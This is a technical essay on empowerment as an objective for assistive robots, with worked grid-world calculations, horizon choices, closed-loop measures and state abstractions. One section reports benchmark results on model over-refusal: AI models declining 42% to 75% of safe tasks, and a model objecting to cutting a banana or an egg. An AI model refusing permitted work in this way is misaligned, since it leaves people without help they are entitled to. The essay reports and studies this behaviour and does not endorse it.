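The most direct way to copy Asimov's ranking of his laws would be to maximise human empowerment first and use the other quantities only to break ties. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested something like this as an alternative to their weights, but Salge and Polani reject it because they expect exact ties to be rare. Nearly every choice the robot makes will change human empowerment slightly, so a robot following a strict order would let itself be destroyed to save the person a thousandth of a bit of empowerment.

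Their laser map is a partial exception, because human empowerment stays constant when the robot is far away. A strict ranking would leave the robot free to look after itself there. But it would still go wrong whenever the robot makes any difference to the person, which is when the ranking matters.

The dungeon companion violated the priority order of Asimov's laws when it saved itself and let the player take a hit. Salge and Polani think a player might well want this, because keeping a helper is worth a minor wound. They make the same point with a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth. Read strictly, the First Law requires the robot to avoid the scratch, although losing all robots would leave people with far less help and protection.

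A weighted sum allows such trade-offs but leaves open how to set the weights. Salge and Polani say only that a bit of human empowerment should usually count for more than a bit of human-to-robot empowerment. They conjecture that the weights would become unnecessary over a long enough horizon. In their argument, people build robots to extend their own options, so a robot that planned far enough ahead would protect itself and respond to people because both increase human empowerment later. The other two quantities would then be short-term stand-ins for human empowerment. No simulation in the paper tests this, and the robot would need a model of the distant future, which no robot in these experiments had.

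### Protection without a concept of harm

Human empowerment sometimes protects people better than a ban on harm. In The Conversation, Salge gives the example of a robot that pushes someone out of the way of a falling object. A rule against pushing people would forbid this, but a shove reduces the person's empowerment far less than a crushed leg would. He also discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which robots confine people to keep them safe. A robot following the First Law could justify this as preventing harm, but confinement lowers human empowerment. Some evidence suggests that people also mind the loss. Salge and Polani cite experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013) in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration.

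Preserving a person's empowerment does not necessarily protect them from pain, as the First Law would require. Suppose a robot gives the person in the two-room example a mild electric shock at every step. They can still reach the same cells, so their empowerment stays the same. Including pain in what the person perceives does not change this, because a shock that comes whatever they do gives an observer no information about their choice. If they could switch the shock on and off, their empowerment would increase.

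The health correction stopped the companion from shooting its player because the game's designers had made every wound weaken a character. In real life, some injuries hurt badly but heal without limiting what the injured person can do, and a correction based on ability would miss them.

A dangerous option raises empowerment as much as a useful one. Suppose that cell 3 has a deep shaft in its floor, that the robot can cover or uncover it, and that the person has a fourth action, jumping. With the door open and a horizon of one step, the person has three possible outcomes when the shaft is covered, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. Uncovering the shaft adds a fourth outcome, the bottom of the shaft, and raises empowerment to 2 bits. With a horizon of two steps, the figures are 2.32 bits covered and 2.58 bits uncovered, so the gain is smaller but still positive.

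The covered shaft scores higher only if the person's chance of accidentally falling exceeds about 12%. If they have a 10% chance of falling whatever they do, the uncovered shaft still scores higher, at 1.63 bits over one step.

In Salge and Polani's cliff example, the only dangerous option they discuss, the agent that could jump is also the one that decides not to. Here the robot decides whether to uncover the shaft and the person decides whether to jump, and nothing makes the person choose by empowerment. (Once the person has fallen, the same robot would do its best to get them out.)

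One can reply that adults are entitled to dangerous options. A home without stairs or kitchen knives would be safer, but few people would want a robot to remove them. In a press release, *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017), Salge likewise says that people do not want robots to protect them "oppressively". This reply works for a competent adult with a knife, but not for a small child, or for an option like the shaft, which hardly anyone would ever want but which still adds to the score.

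### Compliance without orders

The Second Law requires a robot to follow what an order means, but human-to-robot empowerment measures only how much the person's actions affect the robot. A robot that reliably does the opposite of what someone asks can therefore score as well as an obedient one, as in the waving and beckoning example.

The quantity also rises with the number of different responses a person can get from the robot, whether or not those responses are useful. A robot that goes to a different place for each of eight gestures gives the person 3 bits of influence over it, even if they never want it in any of those places. A robot that only stops and starts on command gives them 1 bit, though most people would prefer that robot in an emergency.

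Salge and Polani describe the result as a basis for interaction and do not claim to reproduce the Second Law. Learning the robot's responses and using them as commands is a reasonable way to operate a simple machine, but it leaves the work of understanding to the person. The robot also has no grounds for refusing a harmful order, because in this scheme it does not recognise orders.

### What the authors claim, and what stands in the way

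Salge and Polani say that the three quantities are not a complete or sufficient account of ethical behaviour. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's task, and suggest using empowerment to choose between ways of doing it. In the press release, Salge says only that empowerment might become an important part of ethical behaviour in robots.

Salge and Polani also list obstacles to using empowerment on real robots. The calculation becomes much slower as actions, sensor readings and time steps increase, and in 2017 Salge told Quanta Magazine that this was the main reason he had not moved from games to physical machines. A robot may also avoid unfamiliar situations and other agents at first, because it undervalues what it has not yet learned to predict. Salge and Polani suggest that it would need something like the socialisation of a young animal.

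Designers also have to decide which of the person's perceptions to include, which determines the abilities the robot protects. A robot that considers only where the person can go will not protect their ability to see or speak. The standard formula also uses fixed action sequences, which are a poor fit for a person and a robot who keep reacting to each other.

### Rules in words since 2017

Robots understand language much better than they did when Salge and Polani made their case. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recall that in 2009 roboticists ruled out programming Asimov's laws because "they are in English". A robot that runs on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, can now be given the laws in its instructions. Sermanet and colleagues tried this by asking models whether particular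 actions would break a given set of rules, then comparing the answers with people's judgments of whether the actions were undesirable.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time without rules and 87.6% with Asimov's laws, on scenarios based on US hospital injury reports. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement rose from 90.6% without rules to 92.0% with the laws. Both models could therefore apply the word "harm" to everyday situations quite well, and Asimov's wording made little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, at 94.7%, with six rules that Gemini had written.

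The ambiguity that Salge and Polani described remains. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot following the First Law literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because it injures the patient. They had a language model look for such cases and amend the law, for example by telling the robot to minimise harm. But on their full set of tests, which included prompts telling the model to swap good and bad, the original laws averaged 75.1% and the amended versions between 67.7% and 71.9%. In a live trial, a model applying a longer list of rules objected to cutting a banana, which it classed as a fragile item, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the objection to cutting the banana a failure of common sense, but the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

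More recent tests cover what a robot should do next as well as whether an action is acceptable. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places and shown in AI-generated images. To pass, a model had to choose the right kind of response, identify the hazard and propose a workable action. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of tasks with a sequence of images. None of the six closed-source models accepted more than 2.5% of harmful requests, but on single images they held back on between 42% and 75% of the tasks that were safe to carry out straight away. Disagreement over the right answers explains only a small part of this hesitation, since the majority vote of three further experts matched the reference response in over 90% of the cases they checked.

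Models also have trouble accounting for the robot's own body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), a successor to Sermanet and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether models respect a particular robot's limits. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, reports that no model in that test reasoned about those limits adequately and that models handled text better than video.

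Salge and Polani's claim that robots cannot understand a rule such as "do no harm" is therefore out of date, but their point about ambiguity still holds. The recent failures come more from misjudging a physical situation or choosing an unworkable response. The same difficulty would remain with empowerment, because the robot would still have to predict how a spill, a blade or its own arm will affect the person's options. However, empowerment would penalize excessive caution. A robot that needlessly refuses to pass someone a knife does no harm under the First Law, but it leaves them with fewer options.

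## How far ahead to look, and whether the person can react on the way

The definition of human empowerment leaves the designer to choose the length of the horizon and whether the person commits to a sequence of actions at the start, as in the 2005 definition, or can respond to what happens on the way. These choices interact because being unable to respond is usually a greater disadvantage over many steps than over one.

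### Short horizons and long ones

Suppose the person in the two-room example is in cell 1, at the far end of the room from the door, and the door stays however the robot leaves it.

| Horizon | Door shut | Door open | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 2 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 4 | 1.58 bits | 2.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 5 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 1 bit |

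With a horizon of 1 or 2 steps, the person cannot get through the door in time, so the robot has no reason to open it or to avoid locking it permanently.

A short horizon is less of a problem if the robot can still help at the last moment. Once the person walks up to the door, opening it raises their empowerment by 0.58 bits even at a horizon of 1. But some help takes preparation, such as fetching a key, and some mistakes are too late to fix by the time they come within the horizon. The dungeon companion, for example, ignored its player's wounds until the player was nearly dead.

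A long horizon has the opposite fault. At a horizon of 5, the person can reach all six cells of the open row from any of them, so every cell scores log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The robot can no longer use the score to decide whether to leave the person at the end of the row or in the middle.

The 10-by-10 maze from 2005 shows both faults. At one step, the gap between the best and worst cells is 1.32 bits, and the score depends only on the walls immediately around the agent. At five steps, Salge and colleagues give values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, a gap of 2.06. At ten steps the gap is 1.91, and the agent can reach about 85 of the 100 cells from the best positions. At 100 steps it can reach every cell from any starting point, so the gap is zero. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent finds no situation better than any other. They regard the right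 amount of power and resolution as an open research question.

### What a long horizon still registers

To see why the score is flat, suppose that actions have definite results, the person can always wait, and every move can be undone. If the person can get from state s to state s′, they can also get back, so the same set of states is reachable from both. Once the horizon is long enough to get from any state in that set to any other, every state in it has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the size of the set.

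Suppose that some moves cannot be undone. If the person can move from s to s′, they can reach from s everything they could reach from s′, by going through s′ first. The set of reachable states therefore never grows as the person moves, and with a long enough horizon their score can only stay the same or fall. If cell 6 has a gate that locks behind anyone who enters, that cell scores zero at a horizon of 5, while cells 1 to 5 all still score 2.58 bits, even though cell 5 is right next to the trap.

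An agent that maximised its own long-horizon empowerment in such a world would avoid irreversible losses and otherwise have no preferences. A robot helping a person can also affect the person's empowerment by changing things the person cannot. Unlocking a door that the person has no key for joins two sets of states, and permanently locking it separates them. In the two-room example, this changes the person's empowerment by 1 bit wherever they stand.

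The same lasting loss may barely lower empowerment in a large world. Losing three cells out of six lowers it by 1 bit, but losing three out of 1,000 lowers it by about 0.004 bits. By this count, someone who is shut out of their own kitchen but can still go everywhere else in the city has lost almost nothing.

Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would remove the need to weigh human empowerment against the robot's own safety and responsiveness. Over a long horizon, destroying the robot would reduce the person's empowerment, because the person would permanently lose its help. But the robot's current distance from the person would make no difference, since it could always come back later.

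### Alternatives to one fixed horizon

The simplest alternative is to calculate empowerment at several horizons and add up the results with weights:

$$\sum_{n} w_n\,\mathcal{E}^{h}_n(s \mid \pi_r).$$

If horizons 1 to 5 each have a weight of 0.2, opening the door raises the score of the person in cell 1 by 0.43 bits. With the door open, positions still score differently, with 1.90 bits for cell 1 and 2.33 for cell 3. The weighted score favours options that the person can use soon, because they count at every horizon, but gives some credit for distant ones. The designer now has to choose weights instead of a horizon, though a moderate change in the weights matters less than a hard cut-off.

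A discounted future uses one channel but makes the time of the outcome random. After each step, the outcome is read off with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise the process continues. The person does not know when the outcome will be read. With γ = 0.9, this happens after ten steps on average.

This rewards states that the person can reach early and stay in, since a reading is unlikely to come while they are passing through a state. Walking from cell 1 to cell 4 takes three steps, so if the person goes there and waits, the probability that they are there at the reading is γ². That is 0.81 for γ = 0.9 and 0.25 for γ = 0.5. The open door therefore always has some value to the person in cell 1, but not much if the discount is steep. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* bases its objective on successor features. These are learned summaries of where an action tends to lead, and they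 normally discount later states.

The third alternative keeps the horizon short and adds up the scores of the states the person passes through, as in the total Yang and colleagues use. If a person starts in cell 1 and keeps walking right for five steps, the six one-step scores, without a discount, add up to 8.34 bits with the door open and 6.58 with it shut. The robot now has a reason to open the door early, although the door doesn't affect the one-step score in cell 1.

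If the person stays in cell 1, however, both totals are 6 bits. Such a sum counts help only in places the person is expected to go, so the robot needs to predict their behaviour. The sum is also higher when the person spends time where they have many immediate choices, so a robot that could carry the person would put them down in cell 2 rather than cell 1, even if their bed is in cell 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues score policies from a single state and note that aggregating over visited states can change a policy's score.

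### A lamp that the person can see

All of these variants can still use the open-loop form, in which action sequences are fixed in advance. This form ignores people's ability to react to what they see along the way.

Suppose a coin toss turns a lamp on or off in the first step. The person sees the result and, in the second step, either switches the lamp or leaves it alone, so they can always get the state they want. But the open-loop score for the final state is 0 bits, because it is calculated as if the person had to choose before the coin landed. Whichever they chose, the lamp would be equally likely to end up on or off.

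In the closed-loop form, each action may depend on what the person has seen so far. This makes mutual information a flawed measure of control, because it would also count the world's effect on the person. If a person nods whenever a flickering lamp comes on, the nods carry a lot of information about the lamp even though the person has no control over it.

Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this reverse influence. It goes through the steps in order and counts only what the actions so far reveal about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already revealed:

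$$I(A \to S \mid s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\, S_t \mid s, S_1,\dots,S_{t-1}).$$

The nodding person scores zero, since each nod comes after the state it responds to and does not affect the next one. Closed-loop human empowerment, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it, is the maximum over all rules by which the person could choose each action from the states and actions so far:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{closed}}_T(s \mid \pi_r) = \max\, I(A \to S \mid s, \pi_r) \;\le\; T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,$$

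where |𝒜| is the number of actions available at each step. The bound holds because, once the present state is known, only the latest action affects the next one, and a choice among |𝒜| actions carries at most log₂ |𝒜| bits. For the lamp, the first step contributes nothing and the second contributes 1 bit, so the closed-loop score is 1 bit.

Besides allowing reactions, the formula counts the whole path of states instead of only the last one. The lamp shows the two changes separately:

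| | Only the final state counts | The whole path counts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fixed in advance | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Actions may respond | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The top right entry is 1 bit because an observer who saw the lamp before and after the second step can tell whether the person flipped it, even if the person's eyes were shut. But someone acting blindly could not have used that influence to get the light they wanted.

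Counting whole paths also makes the score keep rising as the horizon grows. From cell 3 with the door open, a person can reach five final cells in two steps but can take nine paths, so counting paths raises the score from 2.32 to 3.17 bits. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' world with seven switches and four goals, the score over T steps is 3T bits if the robot frees the switches and log₂(4T + 1) if it frees the goals. At ten steps that is 30 bits against 5.36. Seven switches have only 128 settings, so their final setting can give at most 7 bits. The rest of the score comes from the many orders in which someone could flip them.

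### How much reacting matters

Around 2010, Capdepuy proposed using directed information for empowerment and showed in an example that feedback increases the score. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from his version because that version is more general. In 2013, however, Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop scores to make little difference in most situations and to take much more computation. Shah and colleagues still used fixed sequences and a single horizon for their flock in 2026.

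Later experiments suggest that the difference is large when the world is noisy. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) uses a whole plan as the channel's input and the final state as its output. A plan can include reactions, such as "flip the lamp if it is off". This is the bottom left entry of the lamp table.

Gregor and colleagues built a grid world with a narrow corridor leading to an open square with a checkerboard pattern. On half the square's cells only left and right are safe, and on the other half only up and down. Any other action drops the agent into a trap from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that cannot see soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. They calculated exact open-loop values for sequences of one to six steps. The values inside the square were low and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximising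 this score would stay in the corridor. Agents that could see learned to move around the square safely.

In a second test, the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. Gregor and colleagues report the results as the approximate number of different states that the agent could reliably reach:

| World | Steps | Fixed sequences | With reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
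| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the open grid, doubling the horizon adds little to either column, much less than the ability to react does. The four-room worlds grow with the horizon, so they do not isolate its effect. All the figures are a learning algorithm's estimates of a lower bound, and part of the gap could reflect how well the algorithm learned in each condition.

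Gregor and colleagues conclude that open-loop sequences are unsuitable even for measuring empowerment. They give the example of a pedestrian in a city, who would almost certainly be run over if they had to choose every step in advance. A robot that scored a person this way would treat a busy street as close to fatal and have a strong reason to keep them indoors. An open-loop score also leaves out much of the value of a robot that asks for confirmation, because a person can't usefully answer an unexpected question until they hear it.

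### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, wanted a closed-loop measure that they could calculate exactly instead of bounding it. In the notation used here, they define it as

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{process}}_n(s) = \max\, I(A_1,\dots,A_n, S_1,\dots,S_{n-1};\; S_n \mid s),$$

where the maximum is again over rules that may respond to everything seen so far. Only the final state counts as the outcome. If the world has no randomness, the value is the same as the open-loop one, so process empowerment also goes flat when the horizon is long and every move can be undone.

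Their main demonstration is a bridge three steps long, with water on both sides and a large open area beyond it. Falling into the water ends all the agent's influence. In the version they map, wind replaces the agent's move with a random one 30% of the time. Open-loop empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences of moves end in the water, so an agent that moves towards higher scores never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily from the near side to the far side. Without wind, the two scores have the same average over the whole world, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger.

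Two further experiments mix empowerment with a preset controller designed for calmer conditions. In a hallway, the controller pushes the agent to the right, and an agent that starts in the middle row runs into a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, either kind of empowerment steers the agent around the obstacle. When noise interferes with at least 20% of the moves, only process empowerment does. On a racetrack, the controller sometimes pushes the agent off the track. With 25% noise, open-loop empowerment fails almost completely, while process empowerment keeps the agent going.

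Tiomkin and colleagues designed these small worlds to make the difference clear, and each contains a single agent acting for itself. They expect process empowerment to matter more when several agents react to each other, as a person and a robot do, but leave this to future work.

Process empowerment can overstate a person's influence, because its formula treats the intermediate states, as well as the actions, as input. It therefore counts randomness that the person sees but does not control. Suppose the lamp's switch is dead and the coin toss alone decides whether the lamp is on. The final state matches the intermediate one exactly, so process empowerment is 1 bit, even though the person has no influence. Directed information is correctly 0. A robot that maximised a person's process empowerment could raise the score by tossing a coin in front of them and leaving the result unchanged.

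Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes this kind of noise. They chose it because an extension of the standard algorithm for channel capacity can calculate it. A purer version would let the person react but count only the effect of the person's actions, and the researchers do not yet have an equally convenient algorithm for that.

Every closed-loop maximum also assumes that the person notices each change and responds perfectly. Gregor and colleagues argue that an option is of no use to an agent that cannot learn how to take it, and the same is true of a reaction that a person cannot learn to make. On a windy bridge, a handrail adds little to the score of someone who corrects for every gust at once, but without it a frail person may be unable to cross at all. A robot that assumes perfect reactions will therefore undervalue the handrail. If it assumes that the person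 cannot react at all, it will undervalue the bridge itself, because crossing in the wind depends on correcting for gusts.

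## Which differences between future states count

So far, every score for the two rooms has counted each cell as a separate outcome. Suppose instead that only the room matters, so that cells 1 to 3 count as one outcome and cells 4 to 6 as another. A person in cell 3 with one step to take cannot leave the room if the door is shut, so their empowerment is 0 bits. If the door is open, they can end up in either room, which gives 1 bit. Opening the door now adds 1 bit instead of 0.58, though only the way of counting outcomes has changed.

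A state abstraction is a rule for deciding which states count as the same outcome. Written φ, it puts every state into a group, and empowerment becomes the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the group they end up in:

$$\mathcal{E}^{h,\varphi}_n(s \mid \pi_r) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, \varphi(S_n) \mid s, \pi_r).$$

In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of groups the person can reach. Merging states can lower the score but never raise it, because the group cannot reveal more about the person's actions than the exact state does. But the robot acts on the gain from opening the door, and this can go up, down or below zero:

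| What counts as a different outcome | Door shut | Door open | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every physical detail | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 |
| The cell | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| The room | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the person is touching a wall or shut door | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |

### From every physical detail to a few features

Merging no states keeps every difference that the person might care about, but it also keeps trivial ones, such as the different scuff marks left on the floor by pushing against the shut door and by standing still. If scuff marks count, the person's three actions have three different results whether the door is open or not, so the robot has no reason to open it. With enough detail, nearly every sequence of actions has its own result, and the score depends on how many movements the person can make and hardly at all on what the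 movements achieve. A prisoner who can move their limbs as freely as someone outside therefore gets the same score.

Even a full description of the final physical state leaves out how the person got there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of wanting to eat an apple after finishing a coffee, where the order matters. A designer can include the history in the state, but this adds still more outcomes.

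Counting only the differences a person can perceive excludes most scuff marks. It is also closest to the original definition by Klyubin and colleagues, which leaves out effects the agent cannot perceive. This makes sense for an agent acting alone, which can't use effects it never notices, but is less convincing for a robot that protects someone else's influence. A person who posts a letter or casts a vote may never perceive the result, but would still object if the robot threw the letter or ballot away.

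The last row of the table shows another problem, using a person in the dark who can feel only whether something is in their way. With the door shut, they can tell a step to the left from a push against the door. With the door open, all three actions feel the same, so a robot that maximises the score for one step keeps the door shut. It could raise the score to 1.58 bits by opening the door and telling the person which cell they are in. So a robot that counts perceived outcomes has a reason to improve what people can perceive, which is often useful. But it would also be rewarded for building a keyboard with 1,000 keys that each bring up a different meaningless picture, because this gives the person almost 10 bits.

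A designer can instead list the features that matter, such as where the person is and whether they can speak. Shah and colleagues represent this choice as a matrix, called a sensor, that selects the parts of the future state an agent tries to control. If the matrix selects everything, this is the same as using the full state. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* says such a list is difficult to draw up for people, and cites work on the similar problem of listing the fundamental capabilities a person needs.

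Learned representations, such as the successor features in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, avoid the need for a handwritten list of which differences count. But a representation trained to predict the future keeps whatever is predictable, such as the effect of a useless switch that always works, and not necessarily what people value.

### Noise as a choice of resolution

Positions, speeds and angles vary continuously, unlike cells and rooms, which are already separate. A person who can slide a handle to any point along a metre without error can choose among infinitely many positions, so the capacity is infinite.

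Giving the person a finite list of actions keeps the capacity finite but doesn't make it useful. The capacity cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, and without noise almost every sequence ends somewhere slightly different, so almost every state reaches that maximum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses a finite list of actions and a probability density for where each sequence leads. Two sequences then count as fully different only if their densities don't overlap, so the width of the densities determines how far apart the outcomes must be.

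The handle shows how much depends on this width. Suppose that the position reading can be off by up to w/2 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the handle can travel a distance L, and L/w is a whole number, the capacity is

$$C = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{L}{w}\right).$$

Suppose the robot can give the person either one handle with a metre of travel or two separate handles with 10 centimetres of travel each.

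| Width of the error, w | One long handle | Two short handles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3.46 bits | 2 bits |
| 1.25 cm | 6.34 bits | 6.34 bits |
| 1 cm | 6.66 bits | 6.92 bits |
| 1 mm | 9.97 bits | 13.32 bits |

The robot prefers the long handle if the error is wider than 1.25 centimetres and the two short ones if it is narrower. The noise level therefore affects which option the robot prefers as well as how much empowerment it calculates for each. As the noise shrinks, the number of things the person can vary independently comes to matter more than how far they can vary each one. Salge and colleagues contrast empowerment with control theory, which measures controllability by counting dimensions, but when the noise is very small the two measures rank options in much the same way.

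Shah and colleagues add noise to their agents' observations partly because real sensors are noisy and partly to keep the capacity finite. Their formula for continuous systems also limits the total size of the actions. A designer can give each feature its own noise level, and these levels act like weights. For example, if noise flips the reading of a switch 11% of the time, the switch counts for half a bit instead of a whole one.

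A designer can base the choice of noise partly on facts about a person's tremor and eyesight, but these facts don't determine how much a difference matters. Someone may notice that a curtain is open a centimetre further and not care, while a surgeon cares about differences much smaller than a centimetre.

### What changing the sensor does

In early grid worlds, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment attracts an agent to places with objects it can move. This depends on which differences between outcomes count. Suppose a person on a long row of cells stands just to the left of a box they can push, and can take up to two steps. They can reach five cells, so if only their own position counts, their empowerment is 2.32 bits with or without the box. If the box's position counts too, stepping right and then back left has a different result from standing still, because the box has moved. This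 makes six outcomes, or 2.58 bits, which gives a robot a reason to leave the box within reach.

In Shah and colleagues' flocking model, each agent's sensor detects only its own heading. When every agent maximises its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues compare this with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, in which each agent tries to keep many different future views available and the flock stays together, moving in one direction. They take the difference as a sign that the choice of sensor matters. It probably does, but the two models also differ in their actions and in how they score the future, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor.

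They also ran a version with 100 agents in which all the others maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The followers lined up with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction. The leader's control over its heading increased, as intended. The sensor detected only headings, so this measure of empowerment could not account for whether the leader would have preferred company.

In some of the early work, the agent can also find its own groupings. Klyubin and colleagues describe a small state machine that receives each action and the sensor reading that follows, and compresses this history into a few "contexts". The agent searches for the machine whose contexts most increase its average empowerment, compared with not distinguishing situations at all. In one of their scenarios, a Sony AIBO robot formed contexts this way. Salge and colleagues define the ideal result as the simplest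 set of contexts that gives as much empowerment as knowing the full state. If a lamp's switch works in opposite ways in two rooms, the contexts must separate the rooms but can ignore the wallpaper.

These contexts group the situations an agent starts from, not the outcomes it can bring about. They leave out details that don't affect what the agent's actions do. Changing the position of a useless switch is an effect of the agent's actions, so if the sensor reports that position, the switch still counts toward the score.

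Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv simplified the other end of the channel, the actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that their "impoverished empowerment" keeps only the action sequences that contribute most to the agent's empowerment, then treats each as a single action and combines them into longer sequences. This reduces the computation, but it still selects actions by their contribution to empowerment, not by their usefulness. Flipping a useless switch that always works can contribute more than opening a useful door that sometimes sticks, so it is more likely to be kept.

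### When irrelevant freedom does harm

Counting irrelevant outcomes does not always make the robot choose badly. Suppose the person in cell 3 can turn a dial with eight positions while walking, and does not care where it is set. If cells and dial positions both count, the person has 16 possible outcomes (4 bits) with the door shut and 24 (4.58 bits) with it open. The dial adds 3 bits in both cases, so the robot still gains 0.58 bits by opening the door.

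If the person has to choose between walking and using a gadget, the gadget's outcomes add to the count instead of multiplying it. A gadget with 1,000 settings raises the number of outcomes from 2 to 1,002 with the door shut and from 3 to 1,003 with it open, so opening the door adds only 0.0014 bits. A robot that only maximises this score still opens the door, but one that also weighs its own safety or battery may leave it shut.

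The worst case is when the robot has to choose between the two kinds of freedom. If it can either open the door or unlock a dial with two positions, it unlocks the dial, because the dial is worth 1 bit and the door 0.58. Such choices are common, since a robot has limited time and a screen has limited space. Irrelevant options are also common. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is, so in any detailed world the states far outnumber the goals.

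### Seven switches and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this worry holds in their world of switches and goals. A person stands in a hub with N rooms leading off it and a board of m switches in front of them. At each of T steps, they can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. Once they enter a room, they stay there. Their goal is to reach a particular one of the N rooms, regardless of how the switches are set.

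The robot can either let the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. Empowerment here is defined over whole paths, and the person can react, although reacting makes no difference because nothing in this world is random.

If the switches work, the person has m + 1 distinguishable choices at each step: flip one of the m switches, or leave them all alone. Trying to enter a room has the same effect as waiting. Anyone who compares the board before and after a step can tell which choice the person made, so every sequence of choices gives a different path:

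$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{switches}} = \log_2 (m+1)^T = T\log_2(m+1).$$

The person cannot reach any of the N goals. If they keep trying to enter the room they want, their path is the same whichever room it is.

If the rooms are open, a path depends only on which room the person enters and at which step. That gives NT paths, plus the one in which they never enter any room:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{rooms}} = \log_2(NT+1).$$

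A person who heads straight for the room they want is certain to get there.

It remains to compare the two counts. If there is at least one more switch than there are goals, so that m ≥ N + 1, then

$$(m+1)^T \;\ge\; (N+2)^T \;\ge\; 1 + T(N+1) \;>\; NT + 1.$$

The middle step is Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + x)ᵀ ≥ 1 + Tx, with x = N + 1. The switches therefore win at every horizon. With four goals, seven switches and three steps, the result is:

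| Interface | Possible paths | Empowerment | Goals the person can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms blocked | 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

The gap of 5.30 bits grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. A person could try to signal on the board which room they want, but this would take only 2 of the 9 bits. Under this policy, the robot would not open the room even if they did.

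Counting whole paths widens the gap but does not cause it. If only the final state counts, the person can change up to three of the seven switches in three steps, which gives 64 settings, or 6 bits. With the rooms open, they can end up in any of five places, including the hub, which gives 2.32 bits. A longer horizon eventually stops adding reachable switch settings, but adding switches still widens the gap without limit, as long as the person has time to use them.

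The result depends on the robot having to choose between freeing the switches and freeing the rooms. A robot that could do both would give the person more empowerment than either policy alone and let them reach their goal. The proof shows that maximising empowerment can leave someone unable to get anything they want, but not how often this would happen in a home or a hospital. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the proof to show that high capacity does not guarantee attainable goals, as part of a longer chain of bounds relating empowerment to a person's ability to reach their goals.

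### Does a good abstraction solve the problem?

An obvious reply is that different switch settings should not count as different future states. If the abstraction ignores the board, every path with the rooms blocked becomes "the person stays in the hub". The switch interface then drops from 9 bits to 0 while the room interface stays at 3.70, so the robot opens the rooms. On this view, the proof shows a problem with careless modelling rather than with empowerment itself.

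The reply is that the designer cannot tell from how this world works that the switches should be ignored and the rooms kept. A person who cannot speak might use the seven switches to signal to a carer and not mind which room they are in. The hub, rooms and board would behave exactly as before, but the right abstraction for this person would keep the board and drop the rooms. A method based only on how the world responds to actions would have to choose the same abstraction for both people, which would be wrong for one of them. Choosing the features that the person can control best would make things worse, because it would favour the board.

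The toggle-board result also relies on a view of what people value. The switches are useless only for the four listed goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a different list would give different numbers. Critics of empowerment therefore can't show that it leads to the wrong interface without saying something about what the person might want.

Choosing an abstraction does bring in values, but it requires assuming much less about a person than specifying a goal does. A designer who ignores the board has decided that the room might matter, but not which room the person wants. Goal inference has to work out which room each person wants, often while they are still changing their mind.

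Some of the missing information might come from data about people in general. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the set of possible goals from what large language models have learned about the world and about human goals. This would mostly require statistics about many people rather than data on the individual. The resulting set would probably count differences between rooms and ignore differences in dust, but it might also ignore the switches of someone who communicates in an unusual way.

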